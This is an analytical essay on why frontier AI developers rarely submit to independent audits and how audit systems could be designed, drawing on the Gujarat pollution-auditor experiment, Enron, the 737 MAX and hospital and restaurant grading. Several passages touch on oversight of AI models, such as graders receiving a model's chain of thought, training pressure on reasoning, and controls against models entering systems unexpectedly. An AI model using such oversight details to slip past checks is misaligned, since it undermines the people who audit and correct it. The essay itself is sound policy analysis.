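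All four companies volunteered, and they have the four highest grades in the AI Safety Index, partly because the index gives credit for outside scrutiny. A finding about Anthropic or OpenAI is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the industry, where practices may well be worse and no outside reviewer has published an account of them.

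## What audits and public grades have achieved in other industries

An auditor is independent if its income, access and future work do not depend on its verdict. METR takes no money from the developers it reviews, but it needs their permission to review them again. Auditors in most other industries are even more dependent, because the firm they examine chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. AEF-1 forbids fees that vary with the result, but a client can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

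Auditors often say that professional standards and fear of losing their reputation keep them honest. Economists tested this claim in India by changing who chose and paid the auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to hire private auditors. The auditors had to visit each factory three times a year, measure its emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Audit firms could not serve the same factory for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could ban those that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were therefore presumably skipping some of the measurements.

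In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 factories. They placed 233 randomly chosen factories under a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

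Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories that hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were over it. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of their readings as just below the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

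Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them, so the improvement was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the factories' emissions again and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10 per cent when it was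 less than one and a half times the limit.

The reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories that hired their own auditors. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the reduction, to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that independence makes auditors report honestly than that it reduces pollution. It also suggests that honest reports change behaviour mainly when someone is willing to punish bad results.

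### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every factory in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues doubted that any of them would have worked well alone. An unchecked auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If factories choose their auditors, those known for leniency still win business, even with some repeat visits. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

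Reported pollution at the factories in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Something else could have changed then, but the jump suggests that accuracy pay helped even after auditors had lost their reason to please the factories. There is also tentative evidence that repeat visits mattered. Auditors became more accurate at the factories that had hired them after the engineers had recently checked their work at one of those factories. There is no comparable evidence for random assignment.

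Gujarat later put only part of the package into practice. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by the research centre behind the study, says that the new guidelines require both random assignment and double-checking. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the study's funders, says that the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had still not started the repeat visits in 2019. Officials read the audit reports instead. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. It is not clear whether the reports remained accurate without the visits.

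The full reform was probably worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimated that it cost about $1,300 per factory and brought about $7,300 in benefits, though they stress that these figures are tentative. Gujarat left out the repeat visits, which were the part of the reform that showed whether auditors were lying.

### Enron and the 737 MAX

Proposals to audit AI are usually modeled on financial auditing, although companies still pay their own financial auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and it went out of business soon after Enron collapsed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Making environmental audits honest*, point out that credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest.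 The agencies gave top marks to their clients' bad investments and helped cause the financial crisis of 2008.

In response to Enron and similar scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002. The Act bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and requires them to replace the partner in charge of each audit every five years. A committee of independent directors now chooses the auditor, instead of the company's managers. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not include this.

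These reforms made careless auditing riskier for audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. It is hard to measure how much Sarbanes–Oxley improved audits, because it applied to all public companies and left no comparison group. In nearly half of the audits that PCAOB inspectors examined in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion. The PCAOB deliberately picks many risky audits to inspect, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

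The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers in the United States do part of the checking themselves. Some of Boeing's employees certify parts of its aircraft on the government's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and it later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who certify aircraft on its behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

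FAA staff also took over the final certification of each new 737 MAX. But in January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new one in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had failed to put back four bolts. The FAA's inspectors had no stake in the sale of the aircraft, but they had not seen that the bolts were missing. Independence removes a reason to overlook faults, but it does not help an inspector find them. An AI auditor with an independent income but no access to training records could similarly miss problems.

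### Grades in restaurant windows

Public grades are meant to influence businesses through their customers rather than through inspectors' powers. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants cards with a hygiene grade of A, B or C, and most restaurants soon had to display them in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

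Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its score. Afterwards, a restaurant earned about 5 per cent more with an A than with a B. The higher scores could have been due to cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records and concluded that the cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent.

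Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have adopted restaurant grades since the study was published in 2003. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the policy debates it identified. But the health benefit disappeared when the paper extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Southern California had suffered a large salmonella outbreak, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994. The original method showed the same "benefit" in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

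In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had declined relative to the rest of California, but conceded that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is a better explanation because it also accounts for the fall in admissions before the cards existed. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on inspection scores and revenue. The cards probably changed how restaurants and customers behaved, but the evidence that they prevented illness is now weak.

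Grades can also lose their meaning over time. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, criticizes how grading works in practice. The Transparency Policy Project reports that researchers found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

Nobody has data comparable to hospital records for AI scorecards, so outsiders cannot check whether companies with rising scores have become more careful. The dispute over Los Angeles's restaurant grades shows that such an effect is hard to establish even with good data and thousands of restaurants.

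### Surgeons and sicker patients

Grades can also do harm. In December 1990 New York began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients at each hospital, and it later added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both from 1992. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, but surgeons can see signs of risk that are not in the statistics, so they could improve their published rates by turning away the patients most likely to die. In one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients.

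*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) measured the effect on patients whom surgeons might have refused. It followed elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, and compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons could not influence who was in this group.

Bypass operations became more common after the report cards, but only among healthier patients, defined as those who had not been in hospital in the previous year. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5 per cent. One of the two main estimates also showed more deaths in this group. Severely ill patients did become more likely to go to teaching hospitals,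 but this benefit did not make up for the harm.

Meanwhile, the death rate among patients who had the operation fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers who looked only at these patients concluded that the cards were improving care. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to healthier patients getting the surgery. Their data ended in 1994, so hospitals may have improved care later.

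An AI developer could improve its grades in a similar way. It could avoid testing for an ability that it suspects its model has, or have scorecard makers grade its best-documented model while its staff use another. A good defence is to calculate the grade over a group that those being graded cannot choose, as Dranove and colleagues did. For example, an auditor could report the share of all models used inside the company that were safety-tested before staff began using them. The auditor would need a complete list of internal models, so a scorecard based on public documents could not include this figure.

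### Audit as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often reassure people without informing them. Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services, with little evidence that it worked. Auditors could rarely judge the work of a doctor or a teacher directly, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling its own work. Organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted. In some places these records had little to do with the real work, and in others people changed their work to suit the records. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people usually responded by demanding more auditing.

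Before the experiment, factories in Gujarat had to submit an audit report every year, even though the regulator thought the reports unreliable and gave them only a cursory review. Auditors sold the reports for less than the cost of the measurements in them. Industry even asked the court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the regulator did not act on the reports, but the requirement remained.

The experiment is also the best reply to Power, because it made the ritual useful with the same auditors and forms. Changing the auditors' incentives eliminated most of the false reports. But this worked because an engineer could return to the same chimney and repeat the reading. Power's criticism remains strong where auditors look only at procedures and nobody can repeat a measurement.

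An audit of an AI developer would include both kinds of work. A second team can draw its own sample of training episodes and count how many graders received the model's chain of thought, but it can't remeasure a company's safety culture in the same way, and its interviews might reasonably lead to a different opinion. ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers a company's management system, so it is closer to what Power described than a check of the graders' inputs would be.

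### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on developers. They also want standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These precautions are sensible, as are legal limits on auditors' financial interests like those in Illinois. But Gujarat's old system also had precautions, including limits on how long a firm could serve a factory, and they achieved little while factories chose and paid their auditors.

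The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay, and the six companies that agreed with the White House to hire auditors will presumably pay for them. An audit fee of $1 million is trivial for a frontier developer but could be a large part of a small auditor's income. A multi-year contract that the developer could not cancel would give the auditor some protection, at least until renewal approached.

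In a pooled arrangement, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. If each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had one audit a year at AAL-2, the fund would need at least $9 million, plus the cost of checking the auditors. If developers still choose their own auditors, the conflict of interest remains, because they can look for a lenient one even if the fee is fixed. Developers should not control the fund either, or auditors would have reason to please the industry as a whole. Donors could pay instead, as they do for METR, but they may have strong views about AI or lose interest in it.

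Insurers would have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Some evidence from finance suggests that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. However, insurance policies have limits and exclusions. An insurer that does not cover a catastrophe, or could not afford to pay for one, has little reason to commission an audit of that risk. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude.

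A regulator could also assign auditors and set their fees, which would be closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. In August 2025, India adopted random assignment of auditors in its national rules for environmental audits. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, criticises the rules because a government official's findings override the auditor's and because nobody has to publish the audit reports.

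Random assignment of auditors would need some changes for AI. Auditors may need months to understand how a developer trains its models, so assigning a new firm every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it takes time to learn a client's business. The regulator would also need the power to make developers cooperate, since an assigned auditor can't do the audit if the company refuses to open its records.

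The evidence best supports the whole Gujarat package, in which someone other than the developer chooses the auditor, a fund pays an adequate fixed fee, and a separate team repeats some of the work. The experiment does not show that any one of these measures would be enough on its own.

### Inspecting the inspectors

Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer for AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit whose standards needed the government's final approval, which is meant to let it keep up with the industry and still have legal authority. They also recommend accrediting auditors at several levels and in specialities, which matters because few firms are likely to be expert in both biological weapons and computer security.

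A similar overseer for AI audits could have its inspection plans leaked, as the PCAOB did. Former PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board was about to inspect. KPMG staff used the lists to review and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. Few people have the skills to audit frontier AI, so an overseer's staff would often have worked for the firms they inspect, or hope to do so. The overseer should keep secret which audits it will inspect until the last moment, even from most of its own employees.

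An AI overseer should also repeat the auditor's measurements, as the engineers in Gujarat did. Inspectors who only read an auditor's files can find missing steps but may not notice that the auditor drew the wrong sample or failed to recognise a fault. The overseer could draw new episodes from the developer's training records and check whether its results agree with the auditor's.

An overseer could also plant faults for auditors to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. With a developer's cooperation, the overseer could copy some training records, edit the copy to show a few graders receiving the model's reasoning, and give it to several audit teams. The share of teams that found the fault would be direct evidence of how good they were. Anthropic's auditing game used the same idea to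 compare methods. The results could also determine part of an auditor's pay, because it is otherwise difficult to reward accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

An agency that accredits auditors has a reason not to find them incompetent, because the finding would embarrass it. In India, a single agency will certify environmental auditors, register them, monitor their performance and arrange their training, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. An AI overseer could reduce this problem by having a separate organisation recheck auditors' work and publish the results.

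### Few clients, fast change and no settled measures

An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 factories a year. If each factory had a 20 per cent chance of a repeat visit to check the team's work, the chance of at least one check in a year was 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96 per cent. A team that audited one AI developer a year would have a 20 per cent chance of being checked each year, and the chance of at least one check would take 14 years to reach 95 per cent. With so few developers, an overseer would do better to repeat part of every audit, and could probably afford to.

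Random assignment is also less effective in a small market. If only three firms are qualified, a developer has a one in three chance of getting its favourite. Each firm would also expect to deal with the same developers again, perhaps in a contract for other work. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market may have more of a reputation to protect, but recent American experience suggests that reputation is not enough without regulation.

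With only nine developers, an experiment like the one in Gujarat also could not reliably compare two audit systems. Researchers might instead randomise within a company, for example by assigning some training runs to an auditor the developer chose and others to one it did not, then having a third team check both. That could show whether auditors miss more faults when the developer chooses them, but every team would still depend on the same company for access.

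AI systems also change faster than factories. The engineers could expect a chimney to be much the same ten days after an audit, but a developer might have changed its model or training software by then. However, an AI auditor's work is easier to repeat in one respect, because a developer can keep the exact model and training records that the auditor examined, whereas smoke disperses. The audit contract would have to require the developer to keep them.

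The lack of settled measures is a more serious problem. Gujarat's limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and engineers used the same equipment and procedures to measure particulates. There is no agreement on how much training pressure a model's reasoning can withstand before it becomes unreliable, and no standard way to measure that pressure. If two audit teams disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, an overseer may be unable to tell whether one was lenient or both made reasonable judgements. For now, the Gujarat method would work best on narrow factual questions, such as whether any grader received the model's chain of thought.

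## Why developers rarely submit to audits

Economists have argued that careful companies should volunteer for audits. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Suppose five AI developers are rated from 1 to 5 on how carefully they build their models, with one developer at each level. Each knows its own level, and an audit would prove it to customers, who pay more for higher quality. Without any audits, customers can only assume that each developer is average, which is 3. The developer at 5 therefore publishes an audit. The remaining four now average 2.5, so the developer at 4 would lose by staying silent and publishes too. The average of the rest falls to 2, and the developer at 3 publishes, followed by the one at 2. The developer at 1 has no reason to publish, but customers know its quality anyway because it is the only one left. Economists call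 this unravelling.

The cost of an audit can stop the process early. If the best developer still silent has quality *q*, the silent group averages (*q* + 1)/2, so by publishing that developer gains

*q* − (*q* + 1)/2 = (*q* − 1)/2.

The developer at 5 gains 2 points by publishing, the one at 4 gains 1.5, the one at 3 gains 1 and the one at 2 gains 0.5. If an audit takes money, time or trouble equivalent to 1.2 points, the top two publish and the other three don't. If it takes the equivalent of more than 2 points, nobody publishes. Frontier AI looks like this last case. Four developers have allowed narrower reviews, but none appears to have completed an audit at AAL-2 or above.

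### What the argument assumes

Unravelling requires that disclosure costs little, that customers can trust what a company discloses, and that they draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the third condition in a laboratory experiment where disclosure was free and lying was impossible.

At New York University, 212 students played 45 rounds each of a game with changing partners. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and the other then guessed it. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher one. In theory, only players with a 1 should have stayed silent. Players revealed a 4 or a 5 almost every time and a 3 in 89 per cent of cases, but a 2 in only 41 per cent. When the first player stayed silent, the average guess was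 2.02, although the hidden numbers averaged 1.58. On average, a player with a 2 therefore lost nothing by hiding it. A repeat at Harvard with 120 people gave similar results.

Overly trusting customers can therefore explain why a mediocre company avoids an audit, but not why the best companies do, because players with high numbers nearly always revealed them. The best developers, who have the most to gain from an audit, must have some other reason to avoid one.

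Developers may avoid audits because they don't know how good their own work is and can't be sure an audit would reflect well on them. Anthropic underestimated the pressure that training had put on its model's reasoning until METR's questions led it to look again. Jin and colleagues also cite a theory that sellers sometimes avoid collecting information about their products so that nobody can demand it. They cite another theory that a company may keep good news quiet because, if it shared the news, it would have to explain its silence when the news was bad. Developers release several models a year, so publishing a good audit of one would make customers wonder about the next if its audit wasn't published.

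Customers may also disagree about what counts as good. The title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests that a company unsure what its audience wants may do best to say nothing. For example, some of Mistral's customers value its published model weights, while some safety specialists count them against the company. An audit that described Mistral's release decisions in detail might please those customers and alarm those specialists. This explanation works less well for plain mistakes, such as training a model on a faulty grader, which no customer wants.

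*Strategic information disclosure (2011)* shows that a company may hide high quality even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers compare products more closely and force prices down. There is little sign of this in AI, where developers eagerly publish test scores that make comparison easier.

The laboratory results suggest a modest remedy. Telling players only the average of the revealed numbers had no effect, but telling them how often people with each number had revealed it improved their guesses and led more players to disclose. Nobody could compile those rates for AI developers, because nobody knows the quality of developers that haven't been audited. The closest practical equivalent is the "assurance tracker" that Brundage and colleagues propose, a public site listing each company's policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions, where customers could at least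 see which entries were blank.

### Customers, investors and insurers who do not ask

The argument also depends on customers rewarding a good audit, but there is little evidence that they do. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. The company has had more outside reviews than any competitor but no full audit, and customers evidently did not insist on one. Weak demand is therefore one of the better-supported explanations, although critics offer it more often than developers do.

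Some customers do seem to care how carefully AI is developed. The three companies with the highest scores for transparency all sell mainly to businesses. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brundage hopes large corporate customers, insurers and investors will start to demand audits. But a customer who wants a careful developer has trouble identifying one, because a careless competitor can make the same promises at less expense. As long as no leading model has had a full audit, a customer who insists on one can't buy a leading model.

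Insurers could change this by charging audited developers less or refusing to insure unaudited ones. Those that cover business interruption could also ask whether an auditor has examined the model a client depends on. Some insurers are interested, including the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer that helps fund AVERI. It has joined an American accountants' association to offer a combined check of a company's security controls and its AI agents, with new tests every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step. However, the product concerns how agents behave and would not show how a developer trained the model inside them.

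The greater difficulty is that it is often unclear whether an insurance policy covers harm from AI. An insurer will not pay to investigate a risk it believes it doesn't cover, or one it has taken on without noticing. Some insurers want to exclude AI explicitly, but exclusions often need government approval. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, and to require that AI companies selling to the state have explicit cover. They point out that government helped settle a similar confusion over cyberattacks. Even so, they expect insurance to work best for everyday risks in using AI, such as an agent deleting a client's files. Nobody has the data to price the more speculative dangers of developing a frontier model.

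Investors have a new reason to ask about audits. In January, Brundage told Kahn that a developer that went public without having hired auditors could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the securities regulator if a failure of its AI then sank its share price. Anthropic has since filed to go public, so this prediction may soon be tested.

Governments are the easiest buyers to change because a single rule can cover a lot of spending. Brundage and colleagues suggest that health and defence agencies buy AI only from developers that have been audited at a stated level by suitably accredited auditors. Such a rule would not affect a company that has nothing to sell to these agencies. Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling products, has no customers who could press it to accept an audit.

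### What an audit costs in money and time

Price does little to explain why the largest developers rarely submit to audits. An AAL-2 audit would cost an estimated $1 million or more, and Anthropic's revenue averaged $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter. Stronger evidence is that METR charges nothing for its reviews, yet Google and Meta have each taken part in only one published review, and xAI in none.

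The price of an audit matters more to small developers. The developer Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million, so a $1 million audit would add about 13 per cent. Either subsidies from a common fund or cheaper audits for companies with less dangerous models would solve this problem.

The audit fee doesn't include the time of the developer's own staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that documents alone are useless to an auditor and that access to people matters most. The staff who can explain a training run are usually also preparing the next one.

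Delaying a release for an audit could cost far more than the audit itself. If releasing a model a month late cost Anthropic 1 per cent of a month's revenue, it would lose about $57 million at its third-quarter rate, or 57 times the lowest estimate for an AAL-2 audit. The true figure is unknown. It might be zero if customers kept paying for the old model, or much higher if they left for a competitor.

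Companies have publicly fought over how long government review can delay a release. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order giving the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release. Technology companies pushed for 14 days, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and the order President Trump signed in June allowed 30. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes industry pushback before the change. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had put off signing the earlier version, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

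The dispute is good evidence that developers dislike waiting, but it concerned government access to finished models. Most of a process audit can be done without delaying a release. An auditor can read a training run's records months later, and METR reviewed the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 when the model was already in public use. Competition therefore explains why developers resist checks before release much better than it explains the lack of an annual audit.

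Competition may also discourage a developer from going first, because a company that takes engineers away from their work for an audit falls slightly behind rivals that do not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A rule covering every frontier developer would remove most of this disadvantage, but a national rule would not cover foreign competitors.

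### Secrets and lawsuits

Developers most readily cite the need for secrecy, as Google did over its training compute and Anthropic did over its redactions. People have stolen research secrets from frontier developers before, so the concern is sincere in at least some cases.

But secrecy is a better reason to restrict what auditors publish than to keep them out. Companies routinely open confidential files to financial auditors, possible buyers, and security firms they hire to break into their systems. Anthropic itself gave METR access similar to that of employees. Every frontier developer has such secrets, so secrecy cannot explain why some admit reviewers and others do not.

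Amodei has said that outside evaluators at Anthropic will be free to publish, but that the company may redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. It may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too harsh, since no developer could let auditors publish everything they saw. But the arrangement needs someone other than the developer to settle disputes over what is proprietary.

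Enclaves and work on the developer's premises already reduce the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues also see promise in zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a certificate that its model met some agreed condition, and anyone could verify it without seeing the model. The proofs still require too much computation to be practical at scale.

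The mention of legal privilege suggests that developers may avoid audits partly because they fear lawsuits, though they seldom discuss this. An audit puts faults in writing, and in an American lawsuit the other side can usually demand relevant documents. If a model later caused harm, a report that had warned of the fault would help to prove that the developer knew about it, whereas a developer without a report could more easily plead ignorance. Jin and colleagues mention a similar theory that drug companies may keep quiet about health risks for fear of litigation.

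If fear of lawsuits is an important reason developers avoid audits, they should disclose the least about the subjects that bring the most lawsuits. Training data fits this prediction, since it has brought several lawsuits and is among the subjects developers disclose the least about. But a desire to protect commercial secrets would produce the same pattern. Fear of lawsuits also did not stop Anthropic from letting METR publish a review that Anthropic had the power to veto, which concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not support its own claim.

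An audit can also help a company in court by showing that it took reasonable care. Legislators could strengthen this incentive by giving audited developers some protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when customers deliberately misuse a system in ways the developer could not have prevented even with the best safeguards.

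### Unclear criteria and scarce auditors

A careful developer gains little from a rigorous audit if a careless competitor can buy a lenient one and advertise it in the same words. Accountants partly solved this problem with common standards, but frontier AI has none that are both detailed and generally accepted. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, points out that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified or what independence requires. Her firm would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. Under it, one company could hire a team to read its training records, while another could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking.

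Developers and critics agree that criteria for audits are missing, but METR has still reviewed companies' evidence and reasoning. Some questions hardly need a standard, such as whether a grader received the model's chain of thought. The lack of criteria therefore explains why audits are hard to compare and why developers get so little credit for them, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody has attempted a full audit.

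The companies could also have done more to write the criteria. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body could agree on common tests fairly quickly, but someone else would need to approve standards written by the companies being examined. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard", and AVERI is working on a more demanding standard for audits.

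Qualified auditors are scarce because the work requires knowledge of both AI and auditing, and people who know AI can earn much more at a developer. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, or some roles will go unexamined. Many of the best candidates have worked for the companies they would audit and may still own shares in them. Even AVERI, which campaigns for independence, accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, and several developers have offered it free use of their models. AVERI discloses this, and no single donor provides most of its money.

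Yet there are very few companies to audit. METR's longest assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Assessments of that size at all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take 252 person-weeks, or a year's work for fewer than six people. A full audit would be much broader, but even if it took ten times as much work, about 55 people could audit all nine companies in a year. Assembling that many auditors would be difficult in a month but quite possible in two or three years. The shortage of auditors limits how thorough audits can be and how soon they can start, but it does little to justify having no audits at all.

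Brundage suggested to Kahn that auditors combine people from accounting firms, security companies, AI safety organisations and universities. He and his co-authors also want to train academics as auditors, because they have many of the technical skills and would benefit from the income. Rules against auditors owning shares in a client would exclude some former employees, at least until they sold their shares.

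The risk of being sued gives auditors their own reason to hesitate. If an audited model causes a disaster, its victims may sue the auditor, whose fee was tiny compared with the damage. A developer might also sue if an honest but critical report lowered its share price. Brundage and colleagues argue that small audit firms may sensibly turn down the most dangerous systems, which need auditing most. The logic is sound, but they give no example of a firm that refused a frontier developer for this reason, and the risk has not stopped METR and Redwood Research from publishing criticism of developers. Lawsuits are probably a bigger worry for established accounting firms, which have more to lose. Legal protection for auditors who follow good practice would help, provided victims could still sue someone.

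### Researchers who test without an invitation

Outsiders who test a model without the developer's invitation usually need an account with the developer, and the terms of service forbid much of what testing requires. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will help write malicious software sends the same requests a criminal would. The company can suspend the account, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit for publishing the results.

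A doctoral student whose project depends on access to a model has reason to choose a less sensitive question, even if the developer never punishes anyone. Developers can also offer special access to researchers they like, who then risk losing it. Even METR has been less willing to contest redactions for this reason.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith or suspend their accounts. Brundage and colleagues support the idea on the condition that researchers follow published rules of engagement, report flaws responsibly, and do not steal or misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the researcher would have to show that they had met these conditions.

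Legislators could write such protection into law, but a company can also offer it voluntarily by publishing its testing rules, naming a contact for reports and promising not to retaliate. Software companies have long made similar promises to people who find security holes. Criminals might pose as researchers, so a company might ask testers to register their accounts in advance, ideally with an independent body that could not reject the company's critics.

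A safe harbour would lead more people to look for faults in finished models and would protect those whom no developer would choose to invite, but it would not give them access to training records.

### Stated reasons, suspected reasons and behaviour

Developers have publicly cited trade secrets, security, competitive pressure and the danger of premature rules. One company declined to take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index because its team was too busy. Critics more often suspect that developers fear lawsuits or embarrassing findings, or see no profit in an audit. A company is unlikely to announce any of these motives, so the lack of a public statement is weak evidence for or against them. How companies act after an obstacle is removed is better evidence.

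Most developers did not come forward even when METR offered audits for free, and customers never required an audit before buying. Then the White House made the same request to several competitors at once, and pressure from a powerful government made refusing awkward and agreeing easier. Six companies signed the September accord, and on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The number of auditors, the state of the audit criteria and the value of trade secrets had not suddenly changed.

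This is encouraging evidence that audits are rare mainly because nobody important required them, but it is limited. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies' first commitments on controls concern keeping models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could check those controls without looking at how anyone trained the models. Stan notes that the companies will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. If the contracts exclude training records, secrecy or fear of what auditors might find will look like a more important obstacle than it does now.

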